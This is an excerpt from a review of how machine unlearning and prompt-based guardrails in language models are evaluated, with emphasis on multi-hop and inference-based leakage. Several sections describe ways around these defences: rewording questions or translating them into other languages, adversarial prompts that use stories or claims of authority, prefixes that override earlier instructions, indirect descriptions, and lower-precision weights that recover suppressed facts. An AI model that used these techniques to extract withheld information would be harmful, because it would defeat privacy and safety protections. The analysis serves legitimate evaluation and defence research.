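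Comparisons between methods tested on the same number of questions remain valid. With 400 questions, the test could easily distinguish both prompt-based methods from a retrained model that had never seen the authors, but it could not distinguish NPO or its variants from that model. This is a clear advantage for unlearning if the goal is to imitate such a model. The score matters less if the goal is only to prevent disclosure, because a filter that refused every forbidden question would also fail the test. Thaker and colleagues argued, about their own filters, that an ordinary user has no retrained model to compare with.

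Evidence on disclosure itself is mixed. While developing a guardrail for repeated forget requests, Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, retested versions of the filter and classifier from the 2024 study. A filter that used Llama-3-8B to judge whether each question fell within the forbidden subject refused between 50% and 68% of the *TOFU* forget questions. With Llama-2-7B, it refused 18% to 23%. These rates are far below those Thaker and colleagues reported, but this filter examined questions rather than answers, so a longer list is not the only possible explanation.

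The trained classifier refused every forget question at all three sizes, which suggests that an increase in size alone need not defeat a guardrail. It still caught at least 92% of the questions when they were reworded in English, but only 49% to 80% in French and 11% to 20% in Russian. It had apparently learned to recognize English questions about these authors rather than the authors themselves.

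### Direct questions under pressure

A direct question can also come with a story or a claim of authority that encourages the model to answer. Gupta and colleagues had a second model write and revise prompts of this kind for the 40 questions about two authors the unlearned models had been trained to forget. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. The four unlearned models leaked in 73% to 84% of cases, compared with 87.5% for the original model. The model unlearned with SimNPO, which had a forget quality of 0.999, gave one author's exact birthplace.

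These leak rates are probably too high. A person checked ten of the replies and found the judge's verdict correct in seven. One reply said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, yet the judge gave it a score of 0.739. Some questions are also easy to guess, such as whether an author is male. The study compares the unlearned models with the unprotected one, but testing a model that never trained on the two authors would show how much of the apparent recovery was luck. Even so, exact matches on several obscure details are hard to explain by guessing, and they show that a model with near-perfect forget quality can still disclose what it was meant to forget.

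Gupta and colleagues did not run these tests on SPUL or ICUL because both had done poorly on plain questions, so the results don't show whether unlearning resists attacks better than prompts do. Testing the two guardrails would have been worthwhile, since they still had forget qualities of 0.27 and 0.41 on the small forget set used for the attacks.

Translating the 40 questions into seven other languages recovered much less, with only 3% of the unlearned models' replies counted as leaks. But the team detected leaks by counting words shared with a reference answer and had not checked their threshold for a leak against human judgement, so they may have missed some correct replies.

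### The limits of a direct question

Direct questions are better at showing that a defence has failed than that it has worked. If a model states an arbitrary fact about an invented author, such as the titles of three novels, the defence has failed, whatever its other scores. If it doesn't, the test has covered only one wording of the question and usually one attempt.

The number of attempts matters because a language model's replies are partly random. If a model reveals a fact in 5% of its replies, a single question will probably miss the leak, but the chance of at least one leak in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses a stricter test called Leak@K, which looks for the forgotten fact across many replies to the *TOFU* questions. One version of the defence it proposes leaked no more than a retrained model did, which is better evidence than a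 single reply without a leak.

Repeating a question tests only that question. A developer who runs such a test, includes mixed questions and checks for collateral loss can fairly claim that a defence works against users who name what they want. That may be enough for many private facts and casual users. The claim does not cover users who reach the same fact through a description or a chain of related facts.

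## Experiments with multi-hop questions

Someone who wants to know who wrote *The Shining* can ask for the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. The question names neither Stephen King nor the novel, so a model instructed to forget King has few cues that the answer is restricted until it starts working it out. In most experiments so far, unlearning has not done much better than such instructions, even though a fact removed from the weights should be missing however a user asks for it.

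### Unlearning one link in a chain

In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) ran an early test using the chains of facts in *MQuAKE*. They made models unlearn single facts and then asked them multi-hop questions that depend on those facts. A model that has unlearned who runs Tesla, for example, should no longer be able to answer "Where was Tesla's chief executive born?"

The main test covered 523 facts and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini. The team used gradient ascent, NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. Each method ruined the model when used alone, so the team combined each one with further training on the retain set. The table gives probing accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the correct answer ranks first among the model's predictions.

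| Method | Llama, direct | Llama, multi-hop | Phi, direct | Phi, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.1 | 89.1 | 81.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.8 | 88.3 | 34.9 | 80.9 |
| DPO | 65.4 | 90.3 | 38.8 | 91.1 |
| NPO | 66.8 | 90.0 | 36.6 | 88.5 |

On Llama, unlearning removed about a third of the direct answers and less than a tenth of the multi-hop ones. The contrast was sharper on Phi, where NPO more than halved accuracy on direct questions while accuracy on multi-hop questions rose. That rise probably has little to do with forgetting, because Phi also improved on multi-hop questions from the retain set. Choi and colleagues suspect that Phi had not learned this material thoroughly before the extra training.

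Some of the surviving answers may be guesses. One question asks which continent contains the home country of Castres Olympique, a French rugby club. Before any unlearning, Llama placed the club in the United Kingdom and still gave the correct answer, Europe. A model that had completely forgotten that the club is French could also answer correctly. This can happen because the test scores only the last step of the chain, while the unlearned fact is a step in the middle. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse to name the continent, and Choi and colleagues leave open how many linked facts unlearning should remove.

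### Drawing the questions from the model itself

A question that ends at the blocked fact gives clearer evidence, because a correct answer discloses it. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, built many such questions by first recording what a model knew before any defence was in place. For Stephen King, the process works as follows:

1. The untouched model answers a range of questions about King, covering who he is, what he is connected with and what few people know about him. A language model rewrites the answers as triples, such as (Stephen King, wrote, The Shining).
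2. The model then answers similar questions about each new entity. The search is breadth-first, which means that it covers everything one step from King before moving on to anything two steps away.
3. The model rates how relevant each triple is to King, and the program drops generic entries such as "books". It also merges different names for the same thing, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King".
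4. The program follows paths through the finished graph and turns them into questions of one, two or three hops.

Without a limit, the second step would soon make the graph unmanageable. The program therefore limits each ring of new entities to a fraction α of the size of the previous ring. If the first ring has *b* entities, the next two have α*b* and α²*b*. With α at 0.8, the graphs for the celebrities in *RWKU* had an average of 57.6 entities after one ring, 103.7 after two and 140.5 after three. Building a graph took between 228 and 1,942 calls to a model, but researchers can reuse the graph for every defence they test on that model.

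A one-hop question about King asks who wrote *The Shining*. A two-hop question asks for the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, and a three-hop question describes the protagonist only as the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel. Some three-hop questions make the blocked name an intermediate step instead of the answer, for instance by asking who is married to the author of the book about Jack Torrance. The generated questions covered about 78% of the facts tested in *RWKU* and 66% of those in *TOFU*, although the program did not use either test set as a template.

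Shah and colleagues tried 12 defences on Llama-3.1-8B. Nine were gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone and with each of two ways of protecting the retain set. Another used task vectors. This method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Unlearning via logit difference (ULD) trains an assistant model on the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the assistant's score for each possible next token from the main model's score.

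The remaining defence was a guardrail prompt describing the model as an assistant that "no longer knows about" the person. Shah and colleagues call this in-context unlearning, but their prompt is a plain instruction without the relabelled examples used in other versions of the method.

### Leakage grows with the number of hops

The table shows the percentage of questions about *RWKU* celebrities that Llama still answered correctly under several of the defences. The figure in brackets is that percentage divided by the untouched model's score on questions of the same length.

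| Defence | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Prompt | 14.7 (15%) | 19.2 (20%) | 28.5 (34%) |
| ULD | 11.2 (11%) | 18.7 (19%) | 28.1 (33%) |
| NPO | 16.2 (16%) | 22.9 (24%) | 30.7 (37%) |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 (20%) | 23.8 (24%) | 31.2 (37%) |
| Task vectors | 28.3 (29%) | 44.5 (46%) | 54.1 (64%) |
| Average of all 12 | 20.1 (20%) | 27.0 (28%) | 33.9 (40%) |

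Dividing by the undefended model's score matters because longer questions are harder even without a defence. With the prompt, the model's raw score roughly doubles between one hop and three. As a share of what the model could answer without the prompt, leakage rises from about 15% to 34%. The prompt left the weights unchanged, so the model still had the knowledge, and longer questions recovered more of it.

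Ten of the eleven methods that change the weights leaked more than the prompt at every question length. The exception was ULD, which leaked less than the prompt on the longer questions, but by half a percentage point or less. ULD also relies on a second model's scores, so its success is weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed from the main model's weights.

The prompt's relative leakage also rose between one hop and three in other experiments, from 19% to 40% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, from 13% to 35% on IBM's Granite 3.2, and from 15% to 39% on *TOFU*'s invented authors. The *TOFU* result helps rule out guessing, because a model cannot work out an invented author's name from general knowledge. On the usual *TOFU* test, ULD had a forget quality of 0.96, close to the maximum, but the model still answered 30.2% of three-hop questions.

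The experiment was small. Each result is an average of three runs, and each run covered two of the 200 people (1% of the targets). The team sampled 100 questions of each kind, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little. The increase with length is more reliable, because it appeared for all 12 defences on all three models when the targets were *RWKU* celebrities.

Two gaps in the evidence are more serious. Shah and colleagues write that they asked only questions the untouched model could answer, but that model got about one in six three-hop questions wrong, so the screening must have been incomplete. They also report no results for a model that never trained on *TOFU*, so readers cannot tell whether a model that answered correctly recalled the fact or inferred it.

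Older tests can also make unlearning look worse than multi-hop questions do. On *RWKU*'s own questions, more than half of which are adversarial, the model scored 39.6 after gradient ascent and 61.2 after task vectors, compared with averages of 24.8 and 42.3 over one, two and three hops. The scoring methods may differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but all eleven weight-changing methods looked worse on the older test. Only the prompt looked better on it, scoring 16.5 against 20.8. The two tests ranked the 12 defences in much the same order (rank correlation 0.87). Multi-hop questions seem to add most when the alternative is plain direct questions.

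### Facts lost around the target

The prompt also hid many facts that it should have left available. Shah and colleagues asked about facts one and two steps from the forgotten ones, such as the protagonist of *The Shining* and that character's occupation. They also took relations that appear often in the graph and asked about them for other subjects. For example, the forgotten facts include King's marriage, so they asked about Jack Torrance's spouse.

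| Defence | One fact away | Two facts away | Same relation, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Prompt | 34.2 | 52.5 | 93.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.6 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| ULD | 74.2 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 76.5 |

With the guardrail prompt, Llama answered only about a third of the questions one fact away from the restricted knowledge, the lowest score of any defence, but it kept nearly all its knowledge of relations in general. Gradient ascent did more widespread damage, including to Llama's answers about other people's marriages and homes.

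A defence must withhold some facts close to the target, as a database censor must, because they may imply the secret. But the prompt did not make the model withhold the right facts consistently, since about a fifth of two-hop questions still led to the blocked answer. A user could fail to learn who a novel's protagonist is, then learn the forbidden author by asking a question that names that protagonist.

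The trade-off was different on MUSE-Books, a test in which a model should forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what a fan website says about them. The prompt leaked less than any other defence at every length, with scores of 4.5, 8.2 and 16.7, but it also preserved the fewest neighbouring facts, at 53.7% one step away. Shah and colleagues had to adapt their procedure for this test because the novels and the fan pages overlap so much, and they consider their framework poorly suited to it.

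They also point out that gradient ascent had a perfect score on MUSE's checks for remembered text and facts, but the model still answered 26.4% of three-hop questions. This comparison is hard to interpret because the same method scores zero on MUSE's measure of general usefulness, and a model with that score should not be able to answer two-thirds of the questions about neighbouring facts.

### Aliases and a possible explanation

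Replacing a name in the middle of a question with an alias made the defences slightly weaker. In two-hop questions, average leakage rose from 27.0% to 29.4%, and leakage with the prompt rose from 19.2% to 22.8%. Giving the models examples of how to solve the questions step by step made almost no difference, with average leakage at 26.9%, so the models could evidently link the facts without help.

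To explain why unlearning fails on longer questions, Shah and colleagues looked at which layers of a model identify each entity. They used PatchScopes, a technique that copies the activations from one layer into a separate prompt designed to make the model put their content into words. When they asked Llama directly who wrote *The Shining*, King became readable in the middle of its 32 layers. When they referred to the novel through its character Jack Torrance, the novel became readable in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32.

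After unlearning, the model could rarely identify King from the direct question. On the two-hop question, it still found the novel in the early layers and King in the later ones. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that unlearning disrupts the route that direct questions usually take through the middle layers but leaves intact a later route that longer questions use.

This hypothesis has little evidence behind it so far. The analysis follows a single example, and the researchers deliberately chose cases where unlearning had worked on the direct question but failed on the multi-hop one. They leave a quantitative test to future work. The second hop also appears in some of the middle layers, so the two routes may be less separate than the hypothesis requires.

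The hypothesis also cannot explain the results for the prompt, an instruction that changes no weights. The prompt's relative leakage rose by 19 percentage points, close to the average of 20 for all 12 defences. Something that affects both kinds of defence may therefore be part of the cause. One possibility is that longer questions differ from the direct ones that developers have in mind when they write an instruction or choose training examples.

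### Guardrails and questions that leave out the name

A question can avoid naming its target without requiring a chain of facts. In *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, Sanyal and Mandal (2025) tested such questions with Harry Potter characters. The paper mainly introduces a new defence, ALU, which passes each answer through several models, but it also measures two existing guardrails, in-context unlearning and a second model prompted to check and edit the first model's answers.

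For example, they asked about Severus Snape indirectly through the subject he teaches, and about Hermione Granger through Viktor Krum's evening at the Yule Ball. GPT-4o scored how well each answer protected the target, with higher scores meaning less leakage.

| Guardrail and question | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5 14B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context unlearning, direct | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| In-context unlearning, indirect | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
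| Checking model, direct | 8.1 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Checking model, indirect | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The checking model gave much better protection against direct questions, but it lost most of that advantage when the questions left out the name. On Qwen, its score fell by more than two-thirds, to slightly below that of in-context unlearning. Prompts meant to override a model's instructions weakened it less, and it scored 5.0 against them on both GPT-4o and Qwen. A user can therefore defeat this guardrail by describing a character instead of naming them, without hostile intent or any knowledge of how the guardrail works.

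GPT-4o, a more capable model, had the highest score in every row, which fits the earlier finding that prompt-based guardrails improve as models get better at following instructions. However, GPT-4o also judged the answers, including some of its own. Sanyal and Mandal did not test unlearned models this way, so the results don't show whether unlearning would have done better.

Some of the failures look avoidable, since certain answers reportedly named the target outright and a keyword search would have caught them. Such a search would not help when the blocked name is only a middle step in the reasoning.

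### Six ways to reach a fact

Multi-hop questions can combine facts in ways other than a chain. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions with six logical structures, drawing on *MQuAKE* and the Harry Potter books. A program found facts that fit each structure, and GPT-4o turned them into a question that had to rely on the forgotten fact without stating it. Other checks removed questions that skipped a step or had more than one right answer.

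The study tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Four of the methods were gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and task vectors. The fifth, PALU, makes the model less certain at the points where a sensitive answer would begin. The sixth, attention shifting, reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set. None of the six is prompt-based, so the study does not compare unlearning with guardrails.

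The main measure compares a model's accuracy on a set of questions before and after unlearning:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

This score has the same name as the *TOFU* measure but is a different quantity. As a percentage, 100 means that the model lost every correct answer and 0 means that it lost none. By this formula, the prompt that Shah and colleagues tested would score about 85 on one-hop questions and 66 on three-hop questions.

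The table gives an example of each structure, the forget quality of task vectors on Llama, and the published scores averaged over all 18 combinations of method and model. The alias example applies the idea to King, and the other examples come from the study or closely follow those in it.

| Structure | Example | Task vectors, Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What was Louis Joseph's country of citizenship? | 59.0 | 44.4 |
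| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | 63.5 | 42.7 |
| Rule applied to a case (modus ponens) | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| Alias (Leibniz's law) | Where was the "King of Horror" born? | 39.8 | 47.3 |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 69.4 | 53.0 |
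| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | If the Minister is not Scrimgeour, who is it? | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| Working backwards (modus tollens) | If every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and X does not, what follows? | 27.6 | 33.6 |

Task vectors reduced Llama's accuracy by 63.5% on chains but by only 27.6% on questions that require working backwards. Testing only chains would therefore have made the method seem more than twice as effective as it was on the backward questions. The weak points also depended on the method. Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors tended to work poorly on elimination, whereas PALU and attention shifting usually worked less well on rules or on working backwards.

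Chains did not consistently leak more than direct questions here. Forget quality was lower for chains in 10 of the 18 combinations and higher in the other eight, and the averages are close. This effect is much weaker than the steady rise Shah and colleagues found. The design may explain the difference, because the forgotten fact is often a middle step. For example, the Louis Joseph chain ends in Europe, not in France, so a correct answer may be a guess and doesn't reveal which country the model was supposed to forget.

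Questions that require working backwards may not test what the model remembers. The Dumbledore question contains everything needed to answer it, so anyone can conclude that X is not his student without knowing the books. If many questions in this group are similar, a low forget quality shows that the model can still reason, but is only weak evidence of what it remembers. Elimination questions have a milder form of this problem, because ruling out one candidate leaves fewer names to guess from.

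Some scores were negative, meaning accuracy rose after unlearning. Attention shifting scored −54.8 on Llama for rules applied to cases and −43.9 for working backwards, and PALU scored −26.0 for rules. Forgetting cannot add knowledge, so the extra training must have changed something else, perhaps how readily the model gives a definite answer. The same kind of change could also be raising or lowering the positive scores, and the formula cannot separate it from forgetting.

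Qian and colleagues also tried to recover answers that unlearning had suppressed. They sampled several replies instead of taking the most likely one, used prompts that emphasize key words, and stored the weights at lower precision, which can erase the small changes that unlearning makes. On Llama, lower precision restored 85.7% of the direct answers that gradient ascent had suppressed and 88.5% of the multi-hop answers. Across all methods, models and attacks, the recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. Gradient ascent had one of the best forget qualities on Llama, but these results suggest that it had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

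Methods that forgot more tended to lose more general ability. In one comparison on Llama, PALU had a forget quality of 93.0 and resisted most recovery attempts, but the model kept only 49.9% of its original score on a broad test of reasoning. RMU kept 99.2% of that score but removed little knowledge. No method did well on all three of forgetting, resistance to recovery and general ability. PALU's forget quality of 93.0 seems inconsistent with its scores by structure on the same model, which range from −26.0 to 80.6, so the two analyses may use different data or settings. The trade-off appeared with all three models, which makes it more credible than any single number.

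### Requests to forget in a conversation

Newer models still struggle when the restricted knowledge is in the prompt itself. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with 50 long, artificial dialogues in which users disclose personal facts and later ask the assistant to forget some of them. In one setup, the model receives the whole transcript, including the request to forget. The facts remain in the prompt, so forgetting depends entirely on following an instruction, much as with a prompt-based guardrail.

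A model earned credit for resisting a question only if it withheld the fact after the request and revealed it in a matching dialogue without the request. On multi-hop questions, the whole-transcript arrangement earned credit 33.5% of the time with GPT-5.6-Luna and 37.4% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Assistants that keep their memories in a separate store scored lower, between 3.4% and 27.2%. The remaining cases are not all leaks, because a model also earned no credit if it never revealed the fact in the matching dialogue.

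In this test, a prefix telling the model to disregard earlier requests weakened the instructions more than multi-hop questions did, lowering the two scores to 9.7% and 25.2%. But the multi-hop example that Xie and colleagues publish is a request for the assistant to combine its notes and say what a named person studied. Because it names both the person and the kind of fact, a model can recognize it far more easily than a chain that leads to an unnamed target.

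### Private people and expert science

Most of this evidence concerns famous people, well-known books and small models whose weights anyone can download. Shah and colleagues tested models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the study by Qian and colleagues had 32 billion. Much larger models could disclose more or less than these, since a more capable model more reliably follows an instruction to forget but is also better at connecting facts.

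Average leakage on three-hop questions was almost the same for *TOFU*'s invented authors (33.7%), who stand in for private individuals, as for *RWKU*'s celebrities (33.9%), even though fewer facts lead to the invented authors. The graphs that Shah and colleagues needed to match the existing tests had an average of 36 entities for the invented authors and 143 for the celebrities. A smaller graph gives a questioner fewer routes to try, but the defences were no better at blocking them.

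Hazardous science is harder to test in this way. Shah and colleagues explain that the method depends on eliciting knowledge from a model, and that models often answer inconsistently about specialized subjects such as new protein compounds. If the model cannot describe the knowledge reliably before unlearning, the program cannot build a sound graph, and there is no reliable baseline for comparison afterwards. Experts could write the questions by hand, but they would first have to decide which harmless facts lead to a dangerous one. Scoring would also be difficult, because in biology or chemistry a developer often wants to withhold a method rather than a name, and a model can reveal part of a method without giving any answer that a simple test would mark as correct.

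## Evaluations that rebuild the facts around a target

A wrong answer to a multi-hop question may mean only that the model failed to combine facts it still has. Some researchers therefore collect the facts a model still affirms after unlearning and check whether the target follows from them.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) formalised this idea in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Let *K* be the facts a model knew, *U* the facts that an unlearning method removed, and *R* a set of logical rules. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact if the target cannot be derived from the remaining facts, *K* without *U*, using the rules in *R*. If the model has lost the target but can still supply the facts needed to derive it, the unlearning is only superficial.

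In one example, the target fact is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. This can be deduced from two other facts: Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father, and Xavier is Camila's husband. The unlearning method must therefore remove the target and at least one of these two facts.

There is usually more than one way to do this. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal blocks every deduction of the target and which contains nothing unnecessary. Wu and colleagues compare what a method removed with the minimal set it came closest to completing, and compute two scores:

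- recall, the share of that minimal set that the method removed;
- accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model still knows.

A perfect method would score 1 on both. Finding the closest minimal set can take an impractical amount of computation, so the researchers generated many sets at random and used the best match. For more than half of the family facts, they found 6 to 17 different sets.

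The researchers first considered using real facts, but public knowledge bases have too many gaps. For instance, one listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not the reverse. So they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and then tried to make the models unlearn 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

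The table gives results for the two larger models. The recall figures are for settings with accuracy of at least 0.8, and the accuracy figures are for settings with recall of at least 0.8.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, recall | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-3-8B, recall | Llama-3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

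No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any of the four models. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other damage, but deep unlearning of a single family fact can require removing more than ten others. The smaller models, GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5, generally did worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models represent the connections between facts better, so removing one fact affects the right related facts.

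Even a score of 0.8 on both measures would be a poor result. A recall below 1 means the method has not completed any minimal set, so at least one deduction of the target is still possible. The random search can miss the best match, so some true recalls may be higher than the published ones. An accuracy of 0.8 means the model has lost about 140 of its 700 facts to forget one. Most of the damage was close to the target. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but was only about 0.6 for family relationships.

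The experiment does not show that deep unlearning is impossible. The methods received only the target fact, with no indication of which premises to remove, and none of them trained on a retain set to limit the damage. A developer who knew the rules could put a whole minimal set on the forget list. This is not possible with real knowledge, because no complete list of its rules exists.

### Searching outward from the subject

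For real facts, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the fixed rules with a judge model and took account of how confident the unlearned model was in each fact. Let *G* be the graph of everything the unlearned model affirms, *e* the target triple, and *f*(*G*, *e*) a judge's score for how strongly *G* supports *e*. A method succeeds at level γ if

*f*(*G*, *e*) ≤ γ

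so γ is an upper limit on how easily someone can still infer the target. Nobody can list everything a language model would affirm, so Wei and colleagues approximate *G* with a supporting subgraph, which they build in four steps:

1. The search starts from the subject of the target triple. A program looks up every entity within three links of the subject in YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph with over a million triples drawn from Wikipedia and other sources.
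2. The program asks the unlearned model whether each of 37 relations holds between the subject and each of these entities. The model can answer Yes, No or Unknown. If it answers Yes with enough confidence, the program adds the triple to the subgraph.
3. The program repeats the process from each entity it has reached, and stops at paths of three links.
4. It then asks which of these entities the model connects to the target's object, and discards every triple that isn't on a path from subject to object.

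To measure confidence, the program takes the probabilities that the model gives to the three possible answers and calculates their entropy:

*H* = −(*p*_Yes log₂ *p*_Yes + *p*_No log₂ *p*_No + *p*_Unknown log₂ *p*_Unknown)

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and about 1.58 when it splits the probability equally among all three answers. A triple enters the subgraph if Yes is the most likely answer and the entropy is no more than 1. This limit is generous, because a model split evenly between Yes and No has an entropy of exactly 1. At that entropy, the probability of Yes can be anywhere from 50% to 77%.

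Llama's raw probabilities needed correcting first, because its confidence was far below its accuracy. Temperature scaling, a standard technique that divides the model's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.475 to 0.031.

The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the subgraph with its entropies and the target triple. Its instructions are to treat the listed triples as true, use no outside knowledge, and give a score from 0 (no logical path to the target) to 5 (a confident direct statement or very strong indirect support). A score of 3 or more means that someone could reasonably infer the target. The final measure, the Unlearning Effectiveness Score, is the average over all targets of

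(judge's score before unlearning − judge's score after) / judge's score before

A result of 1 means that no support for the target remains, 0 means that unlearning made no difference, and a negative number means that the target became easier to infer. Wei and colleagues also calculate a direct score for comparison, where the judge sees only the target triple and the model's confidence in it.

### What the judge could still infer

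The study tested five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 200 targets for each model that it could already recall. Two of the methods were gradient ascent and NPO. A third trains the model on random tokens in place of the right answers. The other two, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, train the model away from its old answers on the forget set while preserving its answers on a retain set.

Each method updated either all the weights or a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA that takes less computation. The researchers presented the targets either as sentences or as questions with the answers Yes, No and Unknown. That made 40 combinations, and the table shows seven of them. The last column is the share of questions about nearby facts to which the model gave the same answer before and after unlearning.

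| Model, format and method | Direct score | Subgraph score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sentences, SCRUB (LoRA) | 0.211 | 0.033 | 99.7% |
| Llama, sentences, NPO (LoRA) | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Qwen, sentences, NegGrad+ (all weights) | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
| Qwen, questions, gradient ascent (LoRA) | 0.474 | 0.289 | 92.9% |
| Llama, questions, NPO (LoRA) | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
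| Llama, questions, NegGrad+ (all weights) | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |
| Qwen, questions, SCRUB (all weights) | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

The subgraph score was at least 20% below the direct score in 33 of the 40 combinations, and at least 30% below it in 27. With SCRUB and LoRA on Llama, the direct score was 0.211 and the subgraph score was 0.033, which is 84% lower. Direct tests therefore usually overstated how well unlearning had worked.

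However, the percentages overstate the problem. In 25 of the 40 combinations, the direct score was already below 0.25, so the method had hardly weakened the target. When the direct score is that low, a small drop becomes a large percentage. Gradient ascent on Qwen went from −0.020 to −0.093, reported as a 365% reduction, although neither score shows any forgetting. The stronger evidence comes from methods that did weaken the target, such as NegGrad+ on Qwen, whose score fell from 0.702 to 0.534 when the judge was given the surrounding facts.

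One of the targets was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of this triple from 0.252 to 1.127, above the limit, so a direct test would count it as forgotten. But the model still gave Yes a probability of about 90% when asked whether B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.134 before unlearning and 0.512 after) and whether Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.110 before and 0.441 after). The judge inferred the target from these two facts. The inference was plausible but not certain, because a company can own buildings by many architects.

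The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly where unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of nearby facts. It was under 20% in seven combinations, and in six of those the model changed more than a quarter of its answers about nearby facts. NegGrad+ on Llama, for example, scored above 0.9 on both measures and would rank among the best results by subgraph score alone, but it left only 17.5% of those answers unchanged.

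The exception was NPO with LoRA on Llama, which removed about 94% of the supporting facts but left 93.6% of the other nearby answers unchanged, so selective removal may be possible. However, the same method and format scored only 0.055 on Qwen, even on the direct test.

Most of the high scores also come from methods that train models on questions with the same three answer choices as the test. A model can do well on this test by learning to avoid the word "Yes". Wei and colleagues noticed that this training sometimes left models unable to choose any of the three answers, and tightened their criterion to detect these cases. They did not test whether these models could still state the facts in ordinary sentences.

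### How reliable the judge is

To check the judge, Wei and colleagues randomly hid some of the facts in the subgraphs of 50 targets to vary the strength of the evidence. Three PhD students scored the results using the same instructions as the judge, which scored them three times. The students' average scores correlated strongly with the judge's. The researchers also read the judge's reasoning on 50 subgraphs and found no case where it used outside knowledge.

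Human scores are an imperfect standard for this task because some subgraphs contain 50 to 100 triples. In one case, the target itself was among the 47 triples, and the model had affirmed it with an entropy of 0.011. The human score was 0, while the judge identified the target and gave a 5.

In another case, the judge gave a score of 1 and the human gave a 4. The target fact was that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The human relied on a triple that wrongly placed Mecklenburg County inside the town of Pineville. The unlearned model had affirmed that triple, and the instructions were to treat every triple as true. A subgraph can therefore contain errors that a real user would reject, or that would lead the user to a wrong answer.

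The judge also receives the target triple, which a user would lack. Deciding whether the evidence supports that triple is easier than finding an unknown answer. The search depends on the target too, because its last step looks for entities connected to the target's object. Someone who already suspects that B+H Architects designed Brookfield Place could confirm it this way, but someone who wants to know who designed the building wouldn't know which connections to look for. The test is therefore better at showing whether a user could confirm a fact they already suspect than whether they could discover it.

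In other ways the test may understate the risk. The search considers only entities and relations in YAGO3-10, so it misses any fact the model has learned that isn't in the graph. That matters most for private people and specialized subjects, which public graphs cover poorly. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that a real attacker might reason better than the judge or the students.

The result also depends on the entropy limit. Unlearning appeared more effective when the researchers lowered the limit to accept only facts the model was surer of, because much of the support for the targets came from low-confidence facts. No single limit is right, since a user who sees only the model's words may not know how confident it was.

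*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by building the reference graph from the text of the Harry Potter books. Its program includes a fact only if the graph contains it and the model picks the right answer, with enough confidence, from four options plus "Unknown". This should keep out most false triples. A judge then checks that the facts on each path support the target, so that a chain of true but irrelevant facts doesn't count.

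They define a path's confidence as the model's confidence in its least certain fact, since a questioner needs every fact in the path. Unlearning succeeds if the model's confidence in the target and in every supporting path falls below a chosen limit. They tested models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, much larger than those in the earlier study, and found that unlearning only the target often left it inferable.

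Neither a low subgraph score nor a correct answer to a multi-hop question shows that the target is still in the weights. Wei and colleagues had no retrained model they could use to check whether it was.

### How guardrails would score

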